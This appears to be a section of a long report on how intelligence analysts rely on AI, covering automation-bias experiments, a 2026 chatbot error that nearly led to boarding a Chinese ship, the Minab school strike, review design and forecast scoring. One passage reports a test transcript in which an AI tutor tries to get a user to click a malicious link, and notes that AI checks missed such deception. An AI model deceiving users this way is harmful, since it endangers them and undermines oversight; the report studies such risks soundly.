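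The suggestions may still have done harm on particular questions. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and most people with assistance failed, although most people without it had succeeded. Several of these involved tedious work, where a suggestion offered a shortcut. On 20 other questions, one suggestion was right but most people still answered wrongly, sometimes because they settled on the first suggestion when the second was correct. Each question had about three responses, so some of these reversals will be due to chance.

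People can also benefit greatly from AI despite automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of 40 clinicians who examined knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2 percent of all diagnoses, to automation bias.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people mainly about the parts where the model's confidence was low. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but every final answer to the test's deception questions was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the case into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about the tutor's behaviour. An analyst who lets a tool break up a question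 about a deceptive source runs the same risk of getting parts that leave out the source's behaviour.

### Why agreement can mislead

People also misjudge how much a machine's answer adds to what they already know. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviews Alex Moehring, a Purdue University researcher who worked on experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers. The AI in the radiology experiment was more accurate than about three-quarters of the roughly 225 radiologists, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their average accuracy. Their assessments did move towards the AI's, but they became more accurate when its assessments were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

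Moehring attributes this partly to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and partly to their not allowing for overlap, as described earlier, since the radiologist and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Two judgments are independent only if, given the truth, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. But a harmless shadow that looks like pneumonia to a radiologist may also look like pneumonia to the AI.

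An example shows why uncertain advice does the most damage. Suppose 10 percent of ships at a port carry weapons, and an analyst and a tool study the same photograph of one ship. Both correctly conclude that the ship has a 30 percent chance of carrying weapons. If the analyst then counts the tool's judgment as new evidence, Bayes' rule gives 62 percent, and the analyst comes to believe that the ship probably carries weapons when it probably doesn't. If both had correctly put the chance at 1 percent, the same mistake would lower it to 0.1 percent, which would hardly change what anyone did.

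Analysts can easily mistake a program's agreement for independent confirmation when it has used the same evidence they have. If the tool displays only a probability, they cannot tell whether they have already counted the details behind it. Agreement between colleagues can be informative because they may have read different files, and analysts may expect the same of the program. This is a form of circular reporting, in which the same information comes back through the machine and looks like corroboration. Such agreement can reassure analysts that they have not misread the evidence, but not that the evidence is true.

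When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overruled it. According to Moehring, they did so mainly because they overestimated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own accuracy well and undervalued the AI. The fact-checkers would therefore benefit more from feedback on their own record, and the radiologists from feedback on the AI's. Both experiments used programs that give a probability for a fixed question. Moehring notes that with generative AI, the best possible use of the advice is harder even to define.

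### Studies with serving analysts

None of these experiments tested serving intelligence analysts, and very few published studies have. The British analysts in the trial of ACH had no AI advice to accept or reject. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020) reports that an experiment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency found that AI and people differ in their tolerance for risk when data is scarce, and that the AI may be more cautious. The experiment did not measure what analysts do with AI advice. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the subject, and reports an expert evaluation of how tools can support analysts without encouraging inappropriate trust.

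Experiments in which people choose between two labels also could not detect overreliance in sensemaking, where people start with a vague idea and refine it. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, suspect that an AI that offers a neat interpretation at that early stage will fix people's attention on it too soon, as colleagues' early insights can. They have no data on this, and they observe that researchers have not discussed overreliance in sensemaking extensively.

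Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study which found that trust in military AI varies with the person, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen. Some participants had seven seconds to judge an aircraft. Analysts usually have more time, and colleagues review their work. But analysts often never find out whether a judgment was right, so they have less chance than people in most professions to learn how far to trust themselves or a tool.

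### Judging before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which overreliance fell when people committed to a judgment before seeing the machine's. An analyst could write down a probability and the main reasons for it before opening an AI draft. The analyst would then start from their own view rather than the draft, and could use the record to check whether later changes were improvements.

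Judging first may also make people cling to what they wrote. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people passed over correct suggestions on some questions where they seemed to have formed a strong opinion on first reading. Suppose that judging first raises w in the ship example from 0.25 to 0.35 but lowers c from 0.95 to 0.92. The analyst now catches seven wrong labels instead of five but also loses more right ones, so the team's accuracy stays at about 81 percent.

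Judging before seeing the machine's answer also gives little protection against a bias the analyst has already absorbed. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, even people's first estimates drifted towards the algorithm's errors.

### Prompts that force reflection

Software can also make people stop and think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts meant to do this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan, such as a missing essential step, and carried it over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only pressed a button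 to proceed.

People prompted to look for assumptions missed the planted errors least often, and people prompted to ask "what if" missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. The paper's summary says that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but it did not do significantly better than no prompt. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the "what if" prompt, but no firm reason to use either.

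A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, links the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. But it also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. Participants rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, although it had the worst results, so an agency that chose between prompts by asking its analysts which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

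### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation meant to help people judge advice can make wrong advice more persuasive. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. A simple statistical model recommended an answer and was right 76 percent of the time on income and 62 percent on reoffending. Some participants also saw reasons written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. These reasons did not significantly improve their decisions, whether shown all at once or one at a time.

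The way the researchers produced the reasons may explain this. They instructed GPT-4 to explain how each fact supported the statistical model's recommendation, but GPT-4 had no information about how the model had reached it. GPT-4 therefore produced arguments for wrong recommendations as well as right ones. If a tool can produce an equally good case for either answer, the case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the answer.

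Li and colleagues then built a program that learned from earlier participants which reasons helped people decide correctly, and showed only those. This made decisions significantly more accurate and reduced overreliance. To copy the method, an intelligence agency would need many similar past cases with known answers, which it seldom has.

*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A link to one sentence in a 200-page report makes checking easier in this way, but a paragraph on why a foreign leader is probably bluffing takes about as much work to check as to write.

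Confidence displays help only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A tool that is right 77 percent of the time and always displays "77 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst cannot use the figure to decide which answers to check. Xu and colleagues found something close to this. On their questions about deceptive assistants, GPT-5-mini was right about 77 percent of the time, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. None of the 39 ways they tried of calculating confidence did noticeably better. On the study's wider set of questions, the best method ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81 percent of the time, so the display failed on deception, where an intelligence analyst would particularly need it.

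The radiology results suggest that a tool should withhold advice when its confidence is low. But analysts would have to know that no advice meant low confidence. If they thought it meant the tool had found nothing suspicious, the change would replace errors of commission with errors of omission.

### Training, effort and responsibility

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadet study suggests training to reduce automation bias could be effective. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts should be able to ask what questions an AI tool can answer, whether its training data resembled the case at hand and what its output represents, but do not need to learn to build such tools. Ellison particularly warns about output that matches expectations, because people examine it less closely. The essay presents no trial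 of such training, and the cadet study did not randomly assign participants to receive any.

Horowitz and Kahn's curve gives a reason to test an introductory AI course before relying on it. If people who know a little about AI follow its advice most readily, a short course could make wary analysts rely on it more. The curve compares different people at one time, so it does not show how a person's reliance changes as they learn. An agency could check this by planting wrong answers in exercises before and after the course.

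The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Making errors easier to correct may be simpler than changing analysts' attitudes to AI. Many drafting tools let an analyst accept a paragraph with one click but require typing to change it. Designers could let the analyst reject a single claim with one click and fix the wording later.

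Reminding people that they are responsible seems to help less. BrainFacts describes research on hiring in which it did not help to tell users that the final decision was theirs, but it did help to show them separate ratings of a candidate on several factors instead of one overall score. An intelligence tool could similarly give separate assessments of a source's access, its past accuracy and the support from other reports, and let the analyst combine them.

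### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on analysts' ability to recognise a wrong answer, which regular use of AI may weaken. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a system improves how well a person and machine perform together in the short term while reducing what the person can do alone. The paper proposes a framework for distinguishing the two effects but does not measure a loss of skill.

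Such a loss could go unnoticed, as the team-accuracy formula shows. Suppose that over several years w falls from 0.25 to 0.10, while the machine's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent and c stays at 0.95. The team's accuracy rises from 81 to 86.5 percent, so a supervisor sees better results. Then an opponent learns to deceive the machine, and its accuracy on the opponent's material drops to 50 percent. The team's accuracy on that material is now 52.5 percent, but it would have been 60 percent if the analysts had kept their old skills.

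The evidence that this happens to analysts is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people doing knowledge work with fluent help from language models felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. The essay-writing experiment that Clark cites had a similar result. Both concern learning while using a tool, so they are most relevant to new analysts who might never acquire a skill. They do not show that an analyst with twenty years' experience would lose one. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's errors after the researchers switched it off, but they had acquired a bias on an unfamiliar task rather than lost an ability.

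Analysts can lose some skills without harm. Forgetting how to maintain a card index, for example, doesn't make them worse at judging a source. The skills worth protecting are those needed to catch the machine's errors, such as reading a raw report closely, noticing that a caveat has disappeared and thinking of an explanation that the draft omits. Working some cases from the raw reports without AI would give analysts practice in all of these. It would also use up some of the time that the tools save, and agencies under pressure to produce more reports may be reluctant to allow that.

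## How a machine error travels from a draft to a decision

When an analyst misses a machine's error, readers of the finished report have to catch it, and they usually see less of the evidence than the analyst did. In spring 2026, one such error got as far as a US military operation against a Chinese ship.

### The report about the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

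*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts a CNN story based on four unnamed sources. According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

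One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that the episode "almost started a war". The second claim is the source's guess at how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes a safer prediction, that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

Much about the episode remains unknown. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN's story did not give the ship's destination. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. An official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added. The accounts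 do not give the analyst's question or the chatbot's exact answer. The chatbot may have hallucinated the components, or misread an ambiguous entry and expressed doubts that the analyst left out.

Accounts also differ on who found the error. Most credit unspecified officials, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. This is probably a slip, because the article's next sentence refers to the chatbot "used by the analyst", and the other accounts say the Special Operations analyst made the mistake. TechSpot's article is also inconsistent. Its subheading says the military nearly attacked the ship, while its text says the military nearly moved to intercept it. All these articles retell CNN's story, so their agreement does not confirm it, and some details changed in the retelling.

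### Where someone could have stopped the error

| Step | What happened, according to CNN's sources | A check that might have caught the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking | The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest | Ask for the exact entry that describes the cargo |
| Reading | The analyst did not notice that the answer was wrong | Compare the answer with the manifest and the intercepts |
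| Drafting | AI put the finding into a standard format | Mark the cargo as a chatbot's inference |
| Releasing | The report circulated within the military | Have a colleague open the original documents |
| Preparing to act | Boarding teams got ready and aircraft took off | Ask for the underlying evidence before launching |
| Last look | Officials examined the intelligence and stopped the operation | This check worked |

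Checking the underlying intelligence revealed the error, and someone could have done this at any earlier step. The analyst could have done it most easily, because they were already working with the intelligence on the manifest. The published accounts do not describe any review between drafting and release, so it is unclear whether a reviewer missed the error or nobody reviewed the report.

The commander's staff could also have asked how plausible the claim was. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and that a report like this is 90 times as probable if a ship carries them as if it does not. The probability is then still only about 0.9 percent:

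1/9,999 × 90 ≈ 0.009

A commander might reasonably want to inspect a ship even at those odds, because missing such a cargo could be disastrous. But when a claim is this unlikely, it is worth spending an hour reading the evidence before aircraft take off.

The boarding never took place, but one success is little evidence of how often the last check works, because people hear about near misses only when someone catches the error. If an operation went ahead on a false report and found nothing, those involved might conclude that the cargo had already left the ship. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before.

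### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives a total of about 180.

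The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy, and The New York Times (2026) reports that its site had once been part of that base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

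The best-supported explanation for the strike is that the US target list still included the school as part of the base. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A US official and another person told The Washington Post (2026) that the investigation pointed to a US strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. These anonymous sources seem to be describing the same investigation, so their agreement is good evidence of what the investigators found but weaker evidence that the findings are correct. The satellite images are independent evidence that the school had separated from the base.

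The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New Arab accuses the US in its headline of ignoring warnings, but its article cites a source who said that the findings never reached the database. If so, the commanders received no warning, and the fault lay in the missing link between the two systems.

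### What Maven and the human checks did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 340 a day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Maven's three main functions as generating targets, matching them with weapons and assessing the damage afterwards. Maven draws partly on the DIA's databases to generate targets.

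Reports conflict on what part AI played in choosing the school as a target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a component of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps other parts of Maven work together. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the error to people, and former military leaders told Semafor that the site had probably been on a target list compiled over decades.

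Most of these accounts can be true together. People may have put the naval base on the list long before the war and failed to remove the school, and Maven may then have recommended the site from the same list. If so, the recommendation repeated an old human error.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which fits US policy but does not establish how much AI contributed. A person who approves a target based on an outdated database entry can make the same mistake as a program that reads the entry.

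It is also unclear which human checks took place. Semafor reports that military lawyers usually examine the target list, and reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice anything odd, they ask for a closer computer comparison of images. The Decoder describes another, optional check called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but reports do not establish whether it did this vetting. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

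Defense One concludes that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could check it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, similarly told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. But the database had been out of date for about ten years, so the speed of the war cannot explain the original error. There may also have been enough time to find it. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets against recent images would take 500 hours, which 63 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. Finding 63 qualified people may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts.

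Speed multiplies the effect of old errors. If 1 percent of the entries in a database are out of date, striking 1,000 targets means hitting about ten wrong sites. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues, in discussing Minab, that AI can amplify existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. O'Connor writes that in 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The Minab strike might also have happened without Maven, since the naval base next door was an obvious target.

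The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of these disputes. Central Command's chief said on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end", but O'Connor reported on November 26 that the Pentagon still had not released the findings. The findings also matter legally. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and Just Security examines what the law requires when the intelligence behind a strike is inaccurate.

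### How a guess comes to look like a fact

A chatbot made a new error in the ship episode, while the error in Minab was old and probably made by people. In both cases, the people preparing to act relied on a record that did not show how weak its basis was. The ship report looked like any other intelligence report. Those checking the school would have needed to know when someone had last compared the entry with the building.

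Each rewrite can also drop a caveat, as the faulty summary of the fictional Halden Star report did. A chatbot's "may contain missile parts" can end up on a commander's briefing slide as "carrying missile parts".

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief essay by practitioners building an AI-based intelligence system, argues that when the finished report is treated as the product, the rival explanations the analyst considered and the doubts about sources "do not travel with the document".

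A standard format can also make a weak claim look stronger. When people wrote every report by hand, the format was some evidence of care, because the writing often exposed claims that had no support. Suppose that 60 percent of true claims but only 2 percent of false ones used to reach a standard report, so that a claim's appearance in one had a likelihood ratio of 30. If AI makes reports so easy to write that 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones get that far, the ratio falls to 4. Appearing in a report would once have raised a claim's probability from 1 percent to 23 percent, but would now raise it to only 4 percent. A reader who has not adjusted for this change will trust the report far too much.

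These figures are invented, and AI could also have the opposite effect. If the drafting program produced a report only when every claim had a supporting passage, fewer false claims would reach the standard format than before. In the ship episode, however, the analyst apparently used AI only to write the text.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Agencies often respond to errors by adding reviewers. If three reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors, and what one misses has no bearing on what the others miss, the share of errors that gets past all three is

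0.3³ = 0.027

or 2.7 percent. But reviewers who all read the same summary will tend to miss the same errors. None of them can see that a caveat is missing unless they open the original document. In the worst case, all three miss exactly the same 30 percent, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Most cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of errors that nobody could detect from the summary, and suppose that reviewers work independently on the rest. For each reviewer still to catch 70 percent of all errors, they must catch a share q = 0.7/(1 − s) of the detectable ones. The share that gets past all three is then

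s + (1 − s)(1 − q)³

| Errors that nobody can detect from the summary | Errors that get past one reviewer | Errors that get past three reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

If all the reviewers share a blind spot that covers 10 percent of errors, adding a fourth reviewer lowers the share of errors that get through only from 11 percent to 10.2 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 10 percent. Giving one of the three reviewers the original documents is more effective. If that reviewer works more slowly and catches only half of all errors, but detects every kind equally well, the share that gets through falls to 7.2 percent, even though this reviewer catches fewer errors than either of the other two.

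Dividing the work can help even more. If one reviewer compares the text with its sources, another checks how recent the data are and a third looks for rival explanations, they are likely to miss different errors. In principle, three reviewers who each miss 30 percent of errors could together catch them all.

The strike in Minab shows why the number of checks can be misleading. If the lawyers and reviewers all worked from the same target database, an error in it could get past all of them. The analyst's 2019 note could have exposed the error, but it was in a different system.

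### Rules on sources and labels for AI text

A sourcing rule could require every claim that someone may act on to link to the original evidence, and require a named person to open that evidence before release. In the ship case, the analyst would have had to find the manifest entry or intercept that identified the components. If there was none, the analyst would have discovered the error at once. But if the chatbot had misread a real entry, the person checking it might have misread it the same way.

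The Cipher Brief proposes storing provenance as structured data, including analysts' decisions about each piece of information, so that the reader of a judgment could examine its basis. It acknowledges that results over a long period have yet to be shown. Agencies that withhold provenance to protect informants could give each informant a coded identifier, which would show that two reports came from the same person without revealing who it was.

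Provenance should include the age of the information. According to The Decoder, the imagery behind the Minab target was seven years old. If the database had required a new image every year, someone would have had to look at the building again, though they might still have overlooked the fence. Such a rule would take little work for buildings, but analysts could not use the same interval for vehicles that move every hour.

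Labels for AI-generated text are simpler, but a single label for a whole report would not be very informative. Once analysts use AI for nearly every report, nearly every report will have the label, whether or not the report is accurate, and readers will learn to ignore it. The label also wouldn't distinguish between using AI to correct the grammar and using it to identify the cargo. In the ship episode, the first use of AI produced the error and the second only made it look official. Labeling each inference as the analyst's or the machine's would be more useful. Analysts might leave out a label that made their work look less valuable, so the software should add it automatically where it can.

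### Prompt logs and second models

In the case of the ship, a log of the analyst's requests and the chatbot's answers would show investigators whether the analyst had asked a leading question, what the chatbot had read and whether its answers had expressed doubt. They could not learn the chatbot's reasons by asking it, because, according to The Cipher Brief, a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its conclusion. A log can prevent an error only if someone reads it in time. An agency could attach the relevant exchange to any report that might lead to the use of force, so that reviewers would not have to search through thousands of conversations.

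A second AI model can check the work of the first, but models trained on similar data may misread a document in the same way. Suppose that when one model misidentifies a cargo, another makes the same mistake 40 percent of the time. Holding back every report on which the two disagree would then stop 60 percent of these errors. The second model needs the original documents, because a reviewer given only the first model's summary, whether human or AI, can't check it against the source.

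AI could be particularly useful for finding outdated data. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that the software flags 90 percent of these and 5 percent of the others. A person would then examine about 59 entries instead of 1,000, and would find nine of the ten errors if they recognised every real one. The tenth would remain on the list, so those in charge could not assume that the data on an unflagged target was current.

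The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If the main cause of the Minab strike was a disconnected database, this is a more sensible response than removing AI from targeting without fixing the database.

### Learning from mistakes

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing harm to civilians, told O'Connor that such harm often results from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing practice. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He also said that militaries do not get AI features that prevent harm to civilians because they seldom ask for them.

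Reviews after mistakes are especially important when different units use different tools. CNN reported that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. One unit may find and fix a weakness in its chatbot while another keeps relying on a similar product. The public learned about the ship from unnamed sources months later. The military may have shared the lesson internally before then, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did or whether the new procedures address what went wrong.

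Reviews also need to cover near misses and ordinary reports that turned out to be false. An agency that investigates only disasters sees the rare errors that got through every check, and may never notice that its analysts catch the same chatbot mistake every week. Analysts will report such errors more readily if doing so won't hurt their careers.

### How much work to delegate

Some intelligence officers think that slow adoption is the greater danger. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier argues that generative AI is increasing the pressure on intelligence agencies to radically change how they serve their customers, and that if they don't, they may become obsolete before they realise it. Admiral Bradley told Defense One in August 2026 that faster analysis with AI lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago. According to CNN's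 sources, the analyst in the ship episode was in Bradley's Special Operations Command.

The Cipher Brief article proposes replacing occasional reports with continuous analysis. Models would process incoming data and update forecasts, and customers could ask for the latest judgment at any time. The article compares this with a trading desk, where analysts constantly revise the value of their positions. AI would collect, sort and present information, while people would make the judgments.

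The comparison with trading shows a weakness in the plan. A trader who discovers an error can often sell the position at a loss, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Publishing a report also gives colleagues a natural point to review it. If customers can query unfinished work at any time, they may act on a judgment before anyone else has checked it.

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warned in June 2026 that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem as well as how quickly they solve it. This makes it harder to leave judgment entirely to people, because a model that sorts the evidence has already influenced what they will judge. Pfaff accepts that AI can make filtering and translation more efficient, but proposes several safeguards:

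- Analysts should distinguish AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used.
- Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and other methods that keep human reasoning central.
- Analysts should use several models alongside human judgment, so that everyone does not reach the same conclusion.
- Training should cover the limits of AI, including hallucination, bias and overconfidence.
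- Agencies should keep audit logs, validate results and investigate the part AI played in mistaken judgments.

Describing the prompts would probably have helped most in the ship episode, because readers would have learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo. For Minab, validating the data would have mattered more. Pfaff does not test the proposals, and some could become formalities. An analyst in a hurry can paste in a prompt that nobody reads, and a colleague assigned to disagree may raise only objections that are easy to answer.

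The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Pfaff and The Cipher Brief's authors both want a record of how analysts reach their judgments. Martin's point that intelligence is itself a form of delegation also suggests that relying on work one cannot check personally is nothing new. The harder question is how much delay a check is worth. A check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > D

where p is the chance that the report is false, d the chance that the check reveals this, L the harm from acting on a false report and D the harm from waiting. Suppose that 5 percent of reports are false, a check catches 70 percent of them, and acting on a false report does 100 times as much harm as waiting for an hour. The expected benefit of an hour's check is then 3.5 times its cost. If acting on a false report does only ten times as much harm as waiting, the check costs more than it saves.

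This favours fast delegation for routine summaries and for threats that leave only minutes to respond. It favours checking the originals in cases like the two from 2026, because a cargo ship travels perhaps 15 to 20 nautical miles in an hour and the school had stood behind its fence for about ten years.

As more people use AI, even very rare errors will happen often. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading models, The Jerusalem Post reports. If each of them asked one question a day, and one answer in a million led to an alarm as serious as the one about the ship, there would be about three such alarms a day.

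## How to measure whether AI improves analysis

An agency that buys an AI tool needs to know whether its analysts' judgments become more accurate, and by enough to justify the cost. The obvious test is to compare the judgments with what later happened. However, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they do not know how accurate they are or what biases they have. An agency with no accuracy records from before it adopted the tool has no baseline for comparison.

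### Why accuracy is hard to observe

The answer to an intelligence question may never become known. CNN could not find out what the Chinese ship was carrying, and outsiders may never learn why the leader of a closed state cancelled a visit. An agency can score only the judgments whose outcomes it learns, and these are not a fair sample. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 ships carried missile parts, and reports named 108 ships, including nine of the ten. Inspectors who board only the named ships will count 99 false alarms but never discover the ship that the reports missed. The best remedy is to check some of the cases that nobody flagged, though this can be slow. Boarding 100 of the other 892 ships at random would give only an 11 percent chance of finding the missed ship.

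Other outcomes come too late to help evaluate an AI model. If an analyst judges that a country will build a nuclear weapon within ten years, the agency may have to wait ten years to find out, and by then it will have replaced the model several times. Analysts can also forecast steps that would have to come first, such as whether the country will expel inspectors this year. Someone who predicts the steps well may still be wrong about where they lead, but the scores arrive in time to be useful. Old cases provide answers immediately, but a language model's training data probably includes them, so asking a current model to predict whether India would test a nuclear weapon in 1998 would mostly test its recall.

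Serious events are also rare, so a useless tool can look very accurate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND report, discusses a system that warns a military base of missile attacks. If an attack comes on one day in 1,000, a system that never raises the alarm is 99.9 percent accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of attacks detected and the share of quiet days without an alarm, so the silent system scores only 50 percent. But no formula can make up for having too few attacks to test a system on. A system that detected all three attacks in its record could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Simulated attacks, or more common and less serious events of the same kind, can provide more cases.

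A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If an agency warns that a neighbouring state is about to invade and the government sends troops to the border, the neighbour might call off the attack. The warning would then look like a false alarm. If 60 percent of such warnings were correct and the response prevented half of the attacks, only 30 percent of the warnings would appear to come true. Analysts can forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody can score that forecast once the government acts. It is more useful to add predictions that the response cannot affect, such as whether the neighbour has already moved field hospitals forward.

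Finally, secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the questions, the evidence and the answers, and the agency that chose a tool has a reason to report success. Researchers who have security clearance but no stake in the tool could partly solve this by scoring the judgments and publishing the totals. Outside researchers can also write unclassified cases that anyone can use to repeat a test.

### The Brier score

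A forecast of 70 percent is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so scoring it takes more than counting correct answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

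| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ship reaches port by Friday | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The government falls within six months | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| The cease-fire breaks down within a week | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The average is 0.54/3, or 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Most of this analyst's score comes from the cease-fire forecast, because squaring gives large errors much more weight.

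The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and the analyst states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The analyst cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Exaggerating to get attention or hedging to avoid blame therefore makes the expected score worse.

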